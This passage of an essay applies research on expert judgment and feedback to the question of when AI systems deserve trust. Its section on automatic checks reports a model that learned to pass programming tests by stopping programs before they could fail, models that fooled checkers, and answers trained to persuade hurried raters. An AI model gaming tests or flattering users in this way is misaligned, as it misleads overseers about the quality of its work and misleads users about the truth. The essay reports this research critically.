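The physician had plenty of practice and quick, clear feedback. He might also have had an excellent Brier score. But a track record can mislead when the judge influences the outcome, however many cases it contains. To detect that influence, someone would have had to compare his patients with others whose tongues he had not touched.

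Feedback can also be accurate but incomplete. Larrick and Feiler describe shop managers who try to learn how much of a product customers want. If some stock is left over, the managers know exactly how much customers wanted, but if everything sells, they know only that customers wanted at least that much. Managers in this position come to underestimate demand, even if they have training in the problem and earn more for being accurate.

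Kahneman and Klein's conditions are necessary for skill but don't guarantee it. Baseball scouts, for example, had good feedback, since they watched many players and could find out how those players' careers went, yet they gave too much weight to whether a player looked like an athlete.

In *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, the software engineer Marc Brooker (2019) applies Hogarth's idea to the design of safe systems. Brooker quotes a later paper by Hogarth and colleagues that separates the setting where people learn from the setting where they use what they learned. An environment is kind when the two match. On this definition, the same experience can be kind preparation for one task and wicked preparation for another, as when a nurse moves from adult patients to newborns.

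### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik compared judgment to looking through a lens. The judge can't see the outcome directly and has to infer it from cues. The Brunswik Society (2025) describes an early application by Kenneth Hammond, who asked ten clinical psychologists to estimate the IQ of 78 patients from four features of their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. The median correlation between each psychologist's estimates and the patients' scores on a standard IQ test was 0.47.

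To find out what limits a judge, researchers calculate two weighted sums of the same cues. One comes as close as possible to the outcomes, and the other comes as close as possible to the person's judgments. The lens model equation combines them:

r = G · Re · Rs + C · √(1 − Re²) · √(1 − Rs²)

- r is achievement, the correlation between the judgments and the outcomes.
- Re is the predictability of the task, the correlation between the outcomes and the weighted sum that best predicts them.
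- Rs is the judge's consistency, the correlation between the judgments and the weighted sum that best imitates them.
- G is matching, the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is 1 if the judge gives the cues the right relative weights.
- C is the correlation between the parts of the outcomes and the judgments that the two sums don't explain. It is positive if, for example, the judge has noticed a valid cue that the researchers left out.

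Suppose that a judge has a G of 0.9 and an Rs of 0.8, and that C is zero. If the task's predictability is 0.9, achievement is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.65

If predictability is 0.2, it is

0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.14

The judge is equally skilled in both tasks, but anyone who saw only the results would think they came from two people, an expert and a fraud. Even a judge with perfect matching and consistency could achieve only 0.2 in the second task.

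Unmeasured knowledge matters most where the measured cues predict little. If C is 0.2, achievement rises from 0.14 to 0.26 in the unpredictable task but only from 0.65 to 0.70 in the predictable one.

### Five decades of lens model studies

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined results from 259 tasks in 78 papers, with almost 320,000 judgments. The 2008 journal version covers 249 tasks from 86 papers and reaches the same main conclusions. In the 2007 version, average achievement was 0.55. Predictability, matching and consistency each averaged close to 0.8, so people were better at these tasks than the literature on bias might suggest.

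The results only partly support Kahneman and Klein. Achievement was higher in more predictable tasks, as the equation implies, with a correlation of 0.40. But predictability had almost no relation to how well people matched the cues or how consistently they used them. People seem able to learn something about a noisy task, although the noise limits how much that learning improves their accuracy.

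Field studies, which use realistic tasks, fit the theory better than laboratory studies, where most tasks were artificial, with two or three unrelated cues. In the field studies, people were more consistent when the task was more predictable, with a correlation of 0.52 across 45 tasks.

The findings on feedback fit Kahneman and Klein's account less well. With practice, people's achievement rose by an average of 0.18 over about 100 trials. But Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that telling people the outcome of each judgment helped, although telling them how the cues were related to the outcome did.

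One reason may be that a single outcome in an uncertain task is weak evidence of whether the judgment was good. If the best possible rule is right 70% of the time, someone who follows it will still seem wrong 30% of the time. A learner who changes the rule after every apparent mistake will soon abandon the best one. A hundred trials may be too few to see past this noise, whereas a fire commander has years to learn. Kahneman and Klein's condition should therefore require feedback that is plentiful enough for the amount of luck in the task, as well as quick and clear.

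Experts in these studies were no more accurate than novices. After adjusting for differences between the tasks, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts were more consistent, but not by enough to make them more accurate overall. This is weak evidence against expertise, because experts and novices mostly worked on different tasks. The average C was 0.17 in the experts' tasks and 0.03 in the novices', which suggests that experts often used information the researchers had overlooked.

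### Why simple formulas do better on weak cues

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions made by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple formulas. The formulas did better in almost every study, even though they used only part of the information the people had. A later review by William Grove and colleagues covered 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine. The formulas did better in 63, people did better in eight, and there was no difference in 65.

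A formula can even do better than the person it imitates. Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to decide from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He worked out how much weight each clinician gave to each of the test's 11 scales, then used those weights to judge new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they came from. Each formula used no information that its clinician lacked, so its advantage must have come from consistency, since people often judge the same case differently when they see it again.

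In the lens model, replacing people with formulas that imitate them raises Rs to 1 and removes any benefit from C. Karelaia and Hogarth estimate that this would raise average accuracy from 0.55 to 0.64. In *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013) found an even greater advantage for such formulas after correcting for measurement error and other flaws in the studies.

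The equation also helps explain why a formula's advantage is greatest when cues are weak. If the judge's consistency is 0.8, a formula would improve accuracy by a quarter in both examples above, from 0.65 to 0.81 and from 0.14 to 0.18. But people tend to be less consistent when a realistic task is unpredictable. If the judge's consistency in the second example fell to 0.5, accuracy would be 0.09, and the formula would double it.

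Weak cues are also hard to notice. Suppose an outcome normally happens half the time, but 55% of the time when a certain cue is present. Among 400 cases with the cue, chance typically moves the share by 2.5 percentage points, so a five-point difference is only just large enough to distinguish from chance. A doctor who sees one such patient a week would need almost eight years to collect 400 cases and would have to remember them all accurately. A statistical program can analyze the same number of cases in a second if a hospital has kept the records.

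*Conditions for intuitive expertise* reports no clear case in these studies of clinicians missing a highly valid cue that the formula used. People usually find such cues if they have enough experience and good feedback. Automatic systems still do better than people when a task is almost perfectly predictable, as with airport trains, because a person's attention sometimes lapses.

Formulas, too, work only when people know which variables to include, have many similar cases with a measurable outcome, and can be fairly sure that circumstances won't change. Klein and his colleagues doubt that these conditions hold in much of the work they study. The first Epic sepsis model, which used the same weights in every hospital, shows how a formula can fail when these conditions aren't met.

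### Judging validity before anyone has shown skill

Kahneman and Klein's theory is most useful if people can tell in advance whether a task has valid cues. If the only evidence that the cues are valid is that experts are good at the task, the theory can explain any success or failure afterwards but can't predict either.

We can sometimes expect low validity without testing anyone. The argument about share prices, for example, depends only on how investors behave. It also shows that people can be skilled even when outcomes are unpredictable. Larrick and Feiler give the example of American football teams, which can all judge young players far better than a novice could but can't consistently outdo one another. Because the teams compete, the cues that everyone knows no longer give any of them an advantage. Experts who fail to outperform their rivals may therefore still have something to teach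 an outsider.

Another method is to fit a formula to past cases and test it on new ones. If the formula predicts better than chance, the task must contain valid cues, whether or not any person has learned them. Failure is less informative, because the formula may lack the right cues. For example, a formula based on the signs of infection published before researchers interviewed the neonatal nurses would have made the task look less predictable than it was.

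Kahneman and Klein disagree about how far to trust intuition in some tasks. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Klein said that most business decisions fall short of high validity but have enough structure to make executives' intuitions worth hearing. Kahneman was more cautious, because he trusts intuition mainly for problems that someone has dealt with many times, as surgeons do, and many strategic decisions are close to unique. Neither offered a measurement that could settle the question.

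Long-term political forecasting is a harder test of the theory. Kahneman and Klein call it a "zero-validity environment", at least to a good approximation. Their main evidence is that Tetlock's experts failed at it. They also argue that if the embryos that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, the twentieth century would have been very different, and nobody could have known how.

The later success of the Good Judgment Project doesn't refute this claim, because most of its questions were about the coming months. Two of Tetlock's other results count against it. Statistical models and even simple extrapolation rules did better than his experts, so valid cues existed that the experts failed to use well. The experts on nuclear weapons also distinguished likely from unlikely nuclear powers almost perfectly over a 25-year horizon.

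Long-term political forecasting therefore seems to have low but nonzero validity for many questions, and its validity varies by subject. The nuclear result rests on very few cases, but it shows why a whole field shouldn't be judged unpredictable because its experts did poorly on average. The thought experiment has a similar weakness, since people can still make good guesses about which states will want nuclear weapons even though nobody in 1880 could have foreseen Hitler.

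### How much practice explains

Practice is part of Kahneman and Klein's theory, and research on it has had mixed results. In 2014 Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald combined studies of deliberate practice, meaning structured activity designed to improve performance. Practice accounted for about a quarter of the differences in people's performance in games, about a fifth in music and sport, and around 1% or less in professions. As the theory would lead one to expect, practice explained more in predictable activities, such as running, than in less predictable ones, such as handling an emergency in an aircraft.

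Practice can be essential in a profession even though the figure for professions is tiny. A surgeon who had never practised would be dangerous, but hospitals only employ surgeons who have. If all surgeons have had enough practice, the differences between them must come from something else. Performance in many professions is also hard to measure, which makes any relation between practice and performance look weaker.

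The results count against the popular idea that 10,000 hours will make anyone an expert. Larrick and Feiler point out that researchers got this number by counting the practice hours of people who had already succeeded, many of whom probably continued because they had talent. Some chess players became grandmasters after only 3,000 hours. Others practise for decades but stop improving because they keep repeating what they can already do.

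### Automatic checks in AI training

Verifiable-reward training gives a language model a kind of practice that people rarely get. Larrick and Feiler compare the ideal learning environment to a video game, where the player gets immediate feedback, can try again after every failure and soon builds up a large sample of experience. A model can try each of thousands of problems several times and get a score for each attempt.

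However, the check may not measure exactly what developers want. In 2025 Yuzhen Huang and colleagues found that simple programs for checking mathematics rejected some correct answers because the model had written them in an unexpected form. Using another language model as the checker reduced this problem, but the model in training sometimes learned to write wrong answers that the checker accepted. The same year, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a model that learned to pass programming tests without solving the problem, for example by making the program stop before the tests could fail.

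For that model, training was a kind environment for learning to pass tests but a wicked one for learning to write programs that work. The better it became at passing tests, the less its score reflected the quality of its code. As in the typhoid case, the judge affected the result that was supposed to show whether the judgment was right.

Feedback may also improve a model's score without teaching it anything about the task. Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025) rewarded a mathematical version of Qwen2.5 at random. Its score on 500 mathematics problems rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so most of the gain seems to have come from abilities the model already had. Models from other companies gained much less from random rewards.

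Mingqi Wu and colleagues then found signs that Qwen2.5 had seen many of these problems in its earlier training. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards reliably improved its performance. This supports the idea that learning something new requires valid feedback. It also means that a rising score alone doesn't show that the feedback caused the rise.

### Human raters and persuasive answers

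Feedback based on people's preferences is also quick, but it measures approval. If raters can't easily tell whether an answer is correct, a model can get higher ratings by sounding correct.

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) tested this by giving people a few minutes to judge a model's answers to difficult reading questions and programming problems. After the model was trained on human approval, people accepted its answers more often, but the answers were no more likely to be correct. Their rate of accepting wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programming problems. People with more time or better tools might have been harder to mislead, and developers can choose raters who know the subject.

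The problem has also affected a widely used model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update within days because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said one likely cause was an additional reward for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. Users who give a thumbs-up like the answer but often don't know whether it is true.

People learn from approval as well. Kahneman told McKinsey Quarterly that companies tend to promote lucky risk takers because people associate leadership with quick decisions and confidence. These managers then conclude from their success that their instincts are good. A manager can be rewarded for sounding sure throughout a career, which may have much the same effect as training a model on hurried readers' ratings.

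### Outcomes that arrive years later

Some of the judgments people most want help with have outcomes that take years to appear, such as whether a treatment prolongs life or a policy reduces poverty. A developer can't wait ten years to score an answer, because the model will be obsolete by then, so developers usually rely on an expert's opinion of the answer instead. If the experts have never had good feedback on such questions, the model will learn their opinions, including any mistakes they share.

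A model can get feedback faster than a person because developers can train it on old questions whose outcomes are already known. In 2025 Benjamin Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on prediction-market questions and had it forecast events that occurred after its earlier training data ended. It became about as accurate as OpenAI's o1, and its probabilities were better calibrated. A human forecaster would need years to get feedback on so many questions.

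This works less well for long-term forecasts. A question about a 25-year period needs a model trained only on earlier text, but developers train models on text from the whole period. There are also few independent cases. Developers could write thousands of questions about the end of the Cold War, but a model that answered them all correctly would have learned from only one event, so in Kahneman and Klein's terms it would have had little opportunity to learn despite all that practice.

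The quality of an AI system's feedback therefore depends on the task as well as the subject. In medicine, a program can check a dose calculation immediately. Raters can say whether an explanation is clear, but may not notice that it is wrong. Nobody can yet check whether advice about a new treatment will help patients in 2040. A model could calculate doses reliably, write persuasive explanations and do no better than guessing on long-term advice. Its expertise would then be fractionated, much like an auditor's.

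### Weak cues and other people's experience

Kahneman and Klein's conditions were meant for human intuition, and a model can sometimes learn where people can't. It can collect weak cues from more cases than any person will ever see. Large numbers of cues are also less of a problem for a model than for people, whose average matching in Karelaia and Hogarth's data fell from 0.88 to 0.71 when a task had more than three cues.

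A program may even find a strong signal that experts have missed. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained one to tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye. It did far better than chance, although eye specialists hadn't known that the photographs contained this information. They had never needed to get it from the photographs, because they could see the patient. People's failure to learn a task is therefore only weak evidence that a program can't.

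Unlike a formula, a language model may answer the same question correctly on some attempts and not on others, as in Kadavath and colleagues' trivia test. A user who asks once gets something closer to a clinician's single judgment than to Goldberg's formula. Averaging many answers makes the result more consistent but doesn't correct a mistake the model makes every time.

Written records are the other main difference. Larrick and Feiler stress that people don't have to learn everything from their own experience. Nobody needs to discover by trial and error which mushrooms are poisonous, and medical students read the results of thousands of studies before they treat anyone. A language model is trained on far more of this collective learning than a student could read. It may therefore identify which treatments work without feedback about any patient. Similarly, people in Karelaia and Hogarth's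 studies improved when told how the cues related to the outcome.

Such knowledge is only as reliable as the feedback behind it. Doctors recommended bloodletting for centuries, and a model trained only on their books would have recommended it too. Records also leave out much of what experts know, because they often can't describe how they reach a judgment. Some of the signs the neonatal nurses used to recognize infection weren't in the medical literature until researchers asked about them, so a model trained on everything published before then would have missed those signs.

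## Which rules for trusting experts apply to AI systems

People who ask an expert for advice usually can't check the answer, and they rarely know whether the expert received good feedback. Socrates raises this problem in Plato's *Charmides* when he wonders whether a person can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use when experts disagree: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by qualified people or bodies, signs of interest or bias, and track records. Each has a counterpart for AI systems, but the counterpart isn't always as good a guide.

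### Arguments and fluency

Much of an expert's argument depends on facts that only people in the field can check, but a layperson can still watch how experts answer each other. If one expert answers every objection and the other repeatedly has no reply, the first probably knows more. Goldman considers quick, smooth replies a much weaker sign, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too.

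The speed and smoothness of a language model's answers are almost no evidence of accuracy, since a model writes as fluently about subjects it usually gets wrong as about those it gets right. A model's ability to answer objections is also weaker evidence than a person's, because a model can produce a plausible reply to nearly anything, and training on the approval of hurried raters can make its wrong answers more persuasive.

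Details that a layperson can check are more useful. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players teamed up with AI systems. On some questions, players answered first, then saw suggestions and explanations from two AI teammates before giving a final answer. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped players abandon wrong answers 12% more often. But players also trusted explanations because they quoted or superficially resembled the question, and these features did not predict whether the AI was right.

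### Agreement among copies

Goldman uses probability theory to work out when a second opinion adds anything. If one expert already accepts a claim, a second expert's agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by

P(second agrees, if the claim is true) / P(second agrees, if the claim is false)

Suppose a claim has an even chance of being true, and each expert accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. The first expert's agreement multiplies the odds by 4, which makes the claim 80% likely. If a second expert reaches the same view independently, the odds multiply by 4 again, and the claim becomes 94% likely. But a follower who believes whatever the first expert believes would agree whether the claim is true or false. Each follower's agreement therefore multiplies the odds by 1, and the claim stays 80% likely however many followers join the first expert. A follower who agrees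 with the first expert only 40% of the time also adds nothing if that rate is the same whether the claim is true or false.

Ten identical copies of a model that always give the same answer are like one expert with nine followers who repeat what the expert says. In practice, copies can disagree, so an answer that many of them give is somewhat more likely to be right. But every copy is likely to repeat an error that was widespread in the training text. Such errors are the main worry in an unfamiliar field, and polling more copies won't reveal them.

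Models from different companies are more independent, but not fully, because they learn from much of the same text. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Suppose a second model agrees with the first 90% of the time when a claim is true and 45% of the time when it is false. Its agreement doubles the odds that the claim is true, which raises the probability from 80% to 89% instead of 94%. People have the same problem to a lesser degree. As Goldman points out, two experts who never influence each other may both have learned from a third.

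Agreement can also make people keep a wrong answer. Gor and colleagues report that when a team in the trivia tournaments had the wrong answer and one of its AI teammates agreed with it, the team failed to adopt a correct suggestion 64.5% of the time.

### Credentials and interests

Goldman treats credentials as a form of expert agreement. A degree means that established experts were satisfied with the candidate's grasp of the methods and facts they consider fundamental, so it is only as trustworthy as those experts. For AI systems, the nearest equivalents are exam results and approval by regulators. But a medical exam covers a small part of what a doctor needs to know, and it is informative partly because the people who take it have also spent years in classrooms and hospitals. A model can pass the same exam without ever examining a patient, and some of the questions may have been in its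 training data.

Approval is more useful when it is limited to a specific use. The program that Shin and colleagues tested on children was approved for adult chest X-rays, so anyone who read the terms would have known that the approval did not cover infants. General-purpose chatbots usually have no such stated limits.

Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies on new cancer drugs as evidence that interests matter. Of the studies funded by nonprofit organizations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A model has no financial interests, but the company that trains and sells it often publishes its test results too. Epic reported better results for its first sepsis model than Michigan did, partly because Epic used an easier definition of sepsis. This need not involve dishonesty, because the developer chooses the test and usually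 has several defensible options.

A bias that affects a whole field is harder for an outsider to notice, because every expert the outsider consults will share it. If AI developers all hire similar raters and train on similar text, asking a second company's model won't expose a bias the models share.

### Track records

Goldman thinks track records may be a layperson's best evidence about experts. He argues that laypeople can often check answers they couldn't have worked out themselves, because many answers become obvious later. Few people today could say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there on that day will know. A car owner who couldn't have diagnosed a fault can see that the mechanic's repair worked. When there are thousands of possible answers, as with medicines for an illness, repeated success is unlikely to be luck.

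On this account, a track record shows expertise only in the field where the person earned it. The rule therefore already includes the limit that the argument about AI systems is meant to establish.

Track records are hard to get for people. A juror, for example, can't look up how often two rival witnesses have been right. A hospital can create one for an AI system by running it on old cases. People also seem to learn quickly from such records. In the trivia tournaments, AI teammates could answer some questions on their own, and players could mute any they no longer trusted. The players knew the systems only by nicknames, and the systems' accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%. According to Gor and colleagues, recent accuracy best predicted whether a team would mute a system, and teams muted more on topics such as music, where the systems did worse. Eight of the nine teams scored more points than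 they would have by never muting, and these teams got 79% of the gain that perfect foresight would have given.

But in 73% of cases they muted a system later than would have been best. One team did react at once when a system was given a description of a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The right answer was Christ. When people and AI disagreed, stated confidence was close to useless for deciding who was right. The systems used models that are now old, such as GPT-4.1, so the stated confidence of newer ones may be more reliable.

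### Experts outside their field

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2019) examines experts who pass judgment in fields where they lack competence. One of them was Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize for his work in chemistry. He later claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could cure colds and treat cancer, but medical researchers tested such doses and didn't find these benefits. People who trusted his medical claims because of his record in chemistry were misled.

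Ballantyne defines expertise as having enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it. Experts can go beyond their expertise without noticing, because many questions draw on several fields. For example, explaining the mass extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs requires palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography, so a geologist who answers confidently may be relying on only one of the four fields needed.

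A scientist who works in another field usually brings some useful skills but hasn't read the literature. A language model, by contrast, has been trained on much of what nearly every field has published, although not on the unwritten knowledge of people such as neonatal nurses. It is less clear whether the model can weigh the published evidence as an expert would, for instance by recognizing that a popular study had a poor sample.

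Ballantyne describes three excuses experts can give. They can say that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, that their own evidence already settles the question, or that their skills carry over. He accepts the first for astrology but thinks outsiders usually know too little about a field to dismiss it. The second is rarely plausible while informed people still disagree. He expects the third to be among the most common and says nobody can tell by introspection whether it is true.

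He describes an experiment from 1908, repeated in 1941, in which boys fired an airgun at an underwater target. Some of the boys first heard an explanation of how light bends at the water's surface, so that the target isn't where it appears to be. When the experimenters changed the depth, these boys needed fewer shots to hit the target than the others. The explanation helped because the same law applies at both depths, but it wouldn't have helped them allow for a strong wind. Developers who claim that a model's reasoning skills carry over are making the same excuse as the experts, but they can test the claim directly, as in the training experiments, instead of relying on impressions.

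Ballantyne also thinks outsiders are often entitled to look into a question but not to hold a confident opinion about it. This rule is practical for AI systems, since a person can ask a model to collect studies and arguments from an unfamiliar field without accepting the model's verdict.

In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley are more tolerant of outsiders. They think outsiders have the necessary skills and evidence more often than most philosophers allow, but add that outsiders must also know how and to whom to defer. Many professions have customs for deferring. For example, a family doctor refers patients to a cardiologist, and colleagues notice if the doctor never refers anyone. A chatbot, by contrast, normally answers the question itself, whatever the subject.

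Many chatbots add a warning to consult a professional, which is a weak substitute for a referral. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022) argues that witnesses who testify outside their field don't avoid the problem merely by saying that they aren't speaking as experts. Nor does a chatbot avoid it by adding a standard warning to a confident diagnosis. To make a proper referral, the chatbot would say which part of the question needs a professional and leave that part unanswered.

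### Reliable systems that nobody can inspect

An expert can sometimes explain a judgment, but nobody can follow every step of a large neural network. Some philosophers think this doesn't matter if the results are reliable. Durán and Formanek (2018) defend this view for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* and call it computational reliabilism. It is a version of process reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs.

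Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- verification and validation, which check that the program calculates correctly and that its results match the world
- robustness analysis, which checks whether the results survive changes in the assumptions
- the history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- the knowledge of the experts who build and use the simulation

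*Beyond transparency* (2025) applies the idea to algorithms in general and contrasts it with the demand to see how they work inside. Its example is an algorithm that classifies suspects as criminals. Someone who could inspect and understand the algorithm might feel justified in accepting its verdict, even though outside evidence, such as its methods and error rates, would show that it is unreliable.

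The approach has trouble with new fields. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) describes it as frequentist at its core, meaning that trust depends on how often the algorithm is right. But that rate depends on which cases someone counts. The adult X-ray program was right on about 90% of children's films overall but only about 75% of those from the youngest children. Both figures are correct, but a parent with a sick baby needs the second. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and for AI systems it means deciding where one domain stops and the next begins.

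Andrea Ferrario, Alessandro Facchini and Alberto Termine argued in 2024 that even a very accurate AI system isn't an expert, because expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that such systems lack. They think a person who has learned to use the system well can form a kind of joint agent with it, and that this agent can be both an expert and an authority. If they are right, a hospital should judge the radiologist and the program together.

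Goldman's definition is closer to reliabilism, since it requires a large stock of true beliefs and the ability to answer new questions correctly. Users can mostly set aside whether a program can have beliefs, because the label doesn't affect its accuracy. Understanding is harder to set aside, because the boys who understood refraction adjusted to a new depth better than those who had only practised. If a system has nothing that serves the same function, its record should be less informative about how it will perform in new conditions. Ferrario and his colleagues' objection would then matter for predicting a system's accuracy as well as for deciding whether it counts as an expert, and researchers could test it by changing the conditions.

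### Two attempts to apply research on experts

*Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (Mars, 2026) argues that AI systems repeat a specific mistake that experts make. The paper claims that when a problem looks like an expert's usual work but has different causes, the expert reliably does worse than a novice. Familiar terms and patterns lead the expert to apply the usual method with the usual confidence. The main example is the physicists and mathematicians who built models for banks before the 2008 financial crisis. Unlike particles, which don't react to a physicist's theory, traders react to one another's models.

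Some AI systems also pass questions to specialized parts. One system may choose between a coding model and a medical model, or between several databases. In another design, called a mixture of experts, a single model contains many small networks, and a router activates only a few of them at a time. Mars describes two ways routing could fail. The router might pick the wrong specialist because of a shared word, for instance by sending a question about how a fishing net handles a load to a specialist in computer networks. Or no suitable specialist might exist, and the router would have to pick the least unsuitable one.

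The paper presents no new results, and its claim about people is stronger than the evidence. The bridge experts who struggled with new rules didn't necessarily end up worse than the novices, and Tetlock's specialists did about as well as experts from other fields. Mars repeatedly cites a study by Hinds to support the claim, but judging by its title, that study is about experts' predictions of how novices will perform, which is a different task. The financial crisis is a single case chosen in hindsight, with no novices for comparison.

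The claim about AI is plausible for a system that sends a whole question to one of several models, but less so for a mixture of experts, where "expert" is mostly a name. The router in a mixture of experts sends each word or piece of a word to experts separately. When Mistral AI examined its Mixtral model in 2024, it found no obvious pattern in which topics went to which expert.

Mars proposes consulting several specialists and treating disagreement as a warning. This should catch some errors, but the same paper says that specialists misled by the same words may all agree on a wrong answer. Agreement among parts of one system has the same weakness as agreement among copies. Another proposal, that a system's uncertainty should rise steadily as questions move away from its specialists' fields, is easier to test.

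In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) use research on experts more optimistically. They want AI judges to evaluate other AI systems' answers in fields such as healthcare, finance and politics. They interview senior experts about how they assess an answer, turn the interviews into written standards, have other experts label examples, and adjust an AI judge until its labels are similar to the experts' labels. Their first judge evaluates answers about political news.

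The table shows how well two experts agreed and how well the judge matched the experts' final labels on new examples. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. F1 combines the share of the judge's labels that are right with the share of the experts' labels that the judge reproduces, and its best value is also 1. The two columns can't be compared because the scores are calculated differently.

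| Judgment | Agreement between experts (alpha) | Match between judge and experts (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source cited | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Whether a state controls the source | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Whether the answer is neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Which way a biased answer leans | 0.65 | 0.79 |

Goldfarb and colleagues also asked two AI coding agents to write their own standards for sources, without help from experts. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the agents scored 0.03 and 0.30 for agreement with the experts about bad sources, compared with 0.79 for the trained judge. The comparison was unfair to the agents, because "bad" partly meant belonging to categories that the experts had drawn up and the agents had never seen. The low scores show that the agents didn't guess the experts' standards, but they don't show that the agents' own standards were worse.

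Goldfarb and colleagues compare their judge only with other experts, so none of these figures measures truth. Goldberg's formulas also imitated experts, but he could compare them with the patients' actual diagnoses. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that expert consensus isn't the same as objective truth, and they haven't yet reported results for factual accuracy.

They cite Kahneman and Klein's two conditions and Shanteau's similar findings to justify relying on experts, and suggest that important tasks in intelligence analysis, law and finance may meet these conditions. Yet Shanteau's list of poor performers includes intelligence analysts, court judges and stockbrokers. Some tasks in those professions may well be learnable, but someone has to show which ones. It is even harder to show that people can learn to judge neutrality, because no later event can reveal whether an answer was neutral.

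All five authors work at Forum AI, which builds such judges, so Goldman's rule about interests applies to them as well as to the AI companies whose self-assessments they criticize. They do respect the limits of expertise in one important way, by saying that a judge for healthcare would need new experts and new standards rather than assuming that success with political news would carry over.

### How an AI system differs from a visiting expert

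A hospital that considers using a language model is in some ways better placed than one that invites an expert from another field. The model has at least encountered the hospital's subject in training. The hospital can also test it on old cases at little cost, which no visiting professor would put up with. If a system is right on a share p of n test cases, the typical error of that estimate is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

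For a system that gets 90% of cases right, the standard error of its measured accuracy is about 4 percentage points after 50 cases and 1 point after 1,000. The result also applies to every copy with the same settings, whereas one doctor's test result is little guide to how another will perform. But detecting rare mistakes takes a large test, because a system that makes no serious error in 100 cases could still make one in about 3% of cases.

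Other differences call for more caution. People often reveal that they are outside their field by hesitating or misusing a term, but a model uses the right vocabulary in every field. Its mistakes also spread further, because a popular model can give the same wrong advice in thousands of clinics on the same day, while a doctor with a wrong idea harms only some of their own patients.

An AI model's track record also goes out of date faster than a person's. A surgeon's results from the past ten years all describe the same surgeon, but developers replace models much more often than that and sometimes change one without changing its name. Goldman accepts the inference that someone trained by proven experts is probably competent too, and a new version of a good model deserves some of the same credit, but relying on this is risky. Huan and colleagues' model, for example, became much worse at following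 instructions after further training on mathematics. A hospital that keeps its test cases can run them again on each new version, so it loses little when a record goes out of date, as long as outcomes arrive quickly.

### A ten-year policy forecast

Suppose a government asks a language model how free preschool would affect mothers' employment. The model has an excellent record on mathematics problems with checkable answers. It gives an 80% chance that, in ten years, their employment rate will be at least three percentage points higher than it would have been without the policy.

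The task has some valid cues, such as the current price of childcare and the results of similar programmes elsewhere. But over ten years, a recession or a new government could matter more than the policy. Parts of the question are much easier, such as how many places the programme will need in its second year, so officials should ask about those separately. The full question also draws on economics, demography and politics, and Ballantyne warns single-field experts about questions of this kind.

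The model's mathematical training gave it feedback on problems that contain all the information needed to solve them, but never rewarded it for predicting what a policy would do. The model may have learned something from published evaluations of earlier programmes, but researchers may be more likely to publish evaluations of programmes that worked. Later training on people's approval could have rewarded convincing predictions, because the raters couldn't check them.

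A local record is hard to obtain because officials can't wait ten years for the outcome. Even then, they would see how many mothers work, but not how many would have worked without the programme. They can still test the model on related questions, such as the results of evaluations published after its training ended or the number of families who will apply next year. For comparison, they should also score a simple rule that always predicts the average effect of past programmes, and specialists in family policy, whose ten-year predictions may not have been scored either.

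Suppose these tests include 20 predictions to which the model gave about 80%, and only 10 came true. The typical error of that 50% is 11 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 28% to 72%. The model is almost certainly overconfident on such questions. If a failed programme would lose twice as much as a successful one would gain, the government should go ahead only if the chance of success is above 67%, by the same rule as for declining to answer. The model's 80% is above this threshold, but the corrected chance probably isn't. Even this correction assumes that the model is no more overconfident about ten years than about the shorter periods in the tests, which is optimistic.

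The model could still be useful. Its mathematical record is good evidence that it can check the programme's budget, and it can find earlier evaluations for officials to read. The record also makes it a better choice than a model that is weak at everything, since models that score well in one field tend to score well in others. But the record is almost no evidence that the 80% figure is right.

### How much an old record is worth

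People may disagree about how much weight to give an AI system's old record compared with new cases. Some might see no need to compare AI systems with human experts, because people can simply test a system in the new field. Others might consider even those tests unnecessary, because they expect a system with strong general reasoning to do well anywhere.

Suppose that the old record alone would lead people to expect an accuracy of a in the new field, and that they consider it worth m test cases there. If the system then gets k out of n new cases right, a reasonable estimate of its accuracy is

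(m × a + k) / (m + n)

The table assumes an expected accuracy of 90% and a system that gets half of the new cases right.

| The old record is worth | Estimate after 40 new cases | Estimate after 1,000 new cases |
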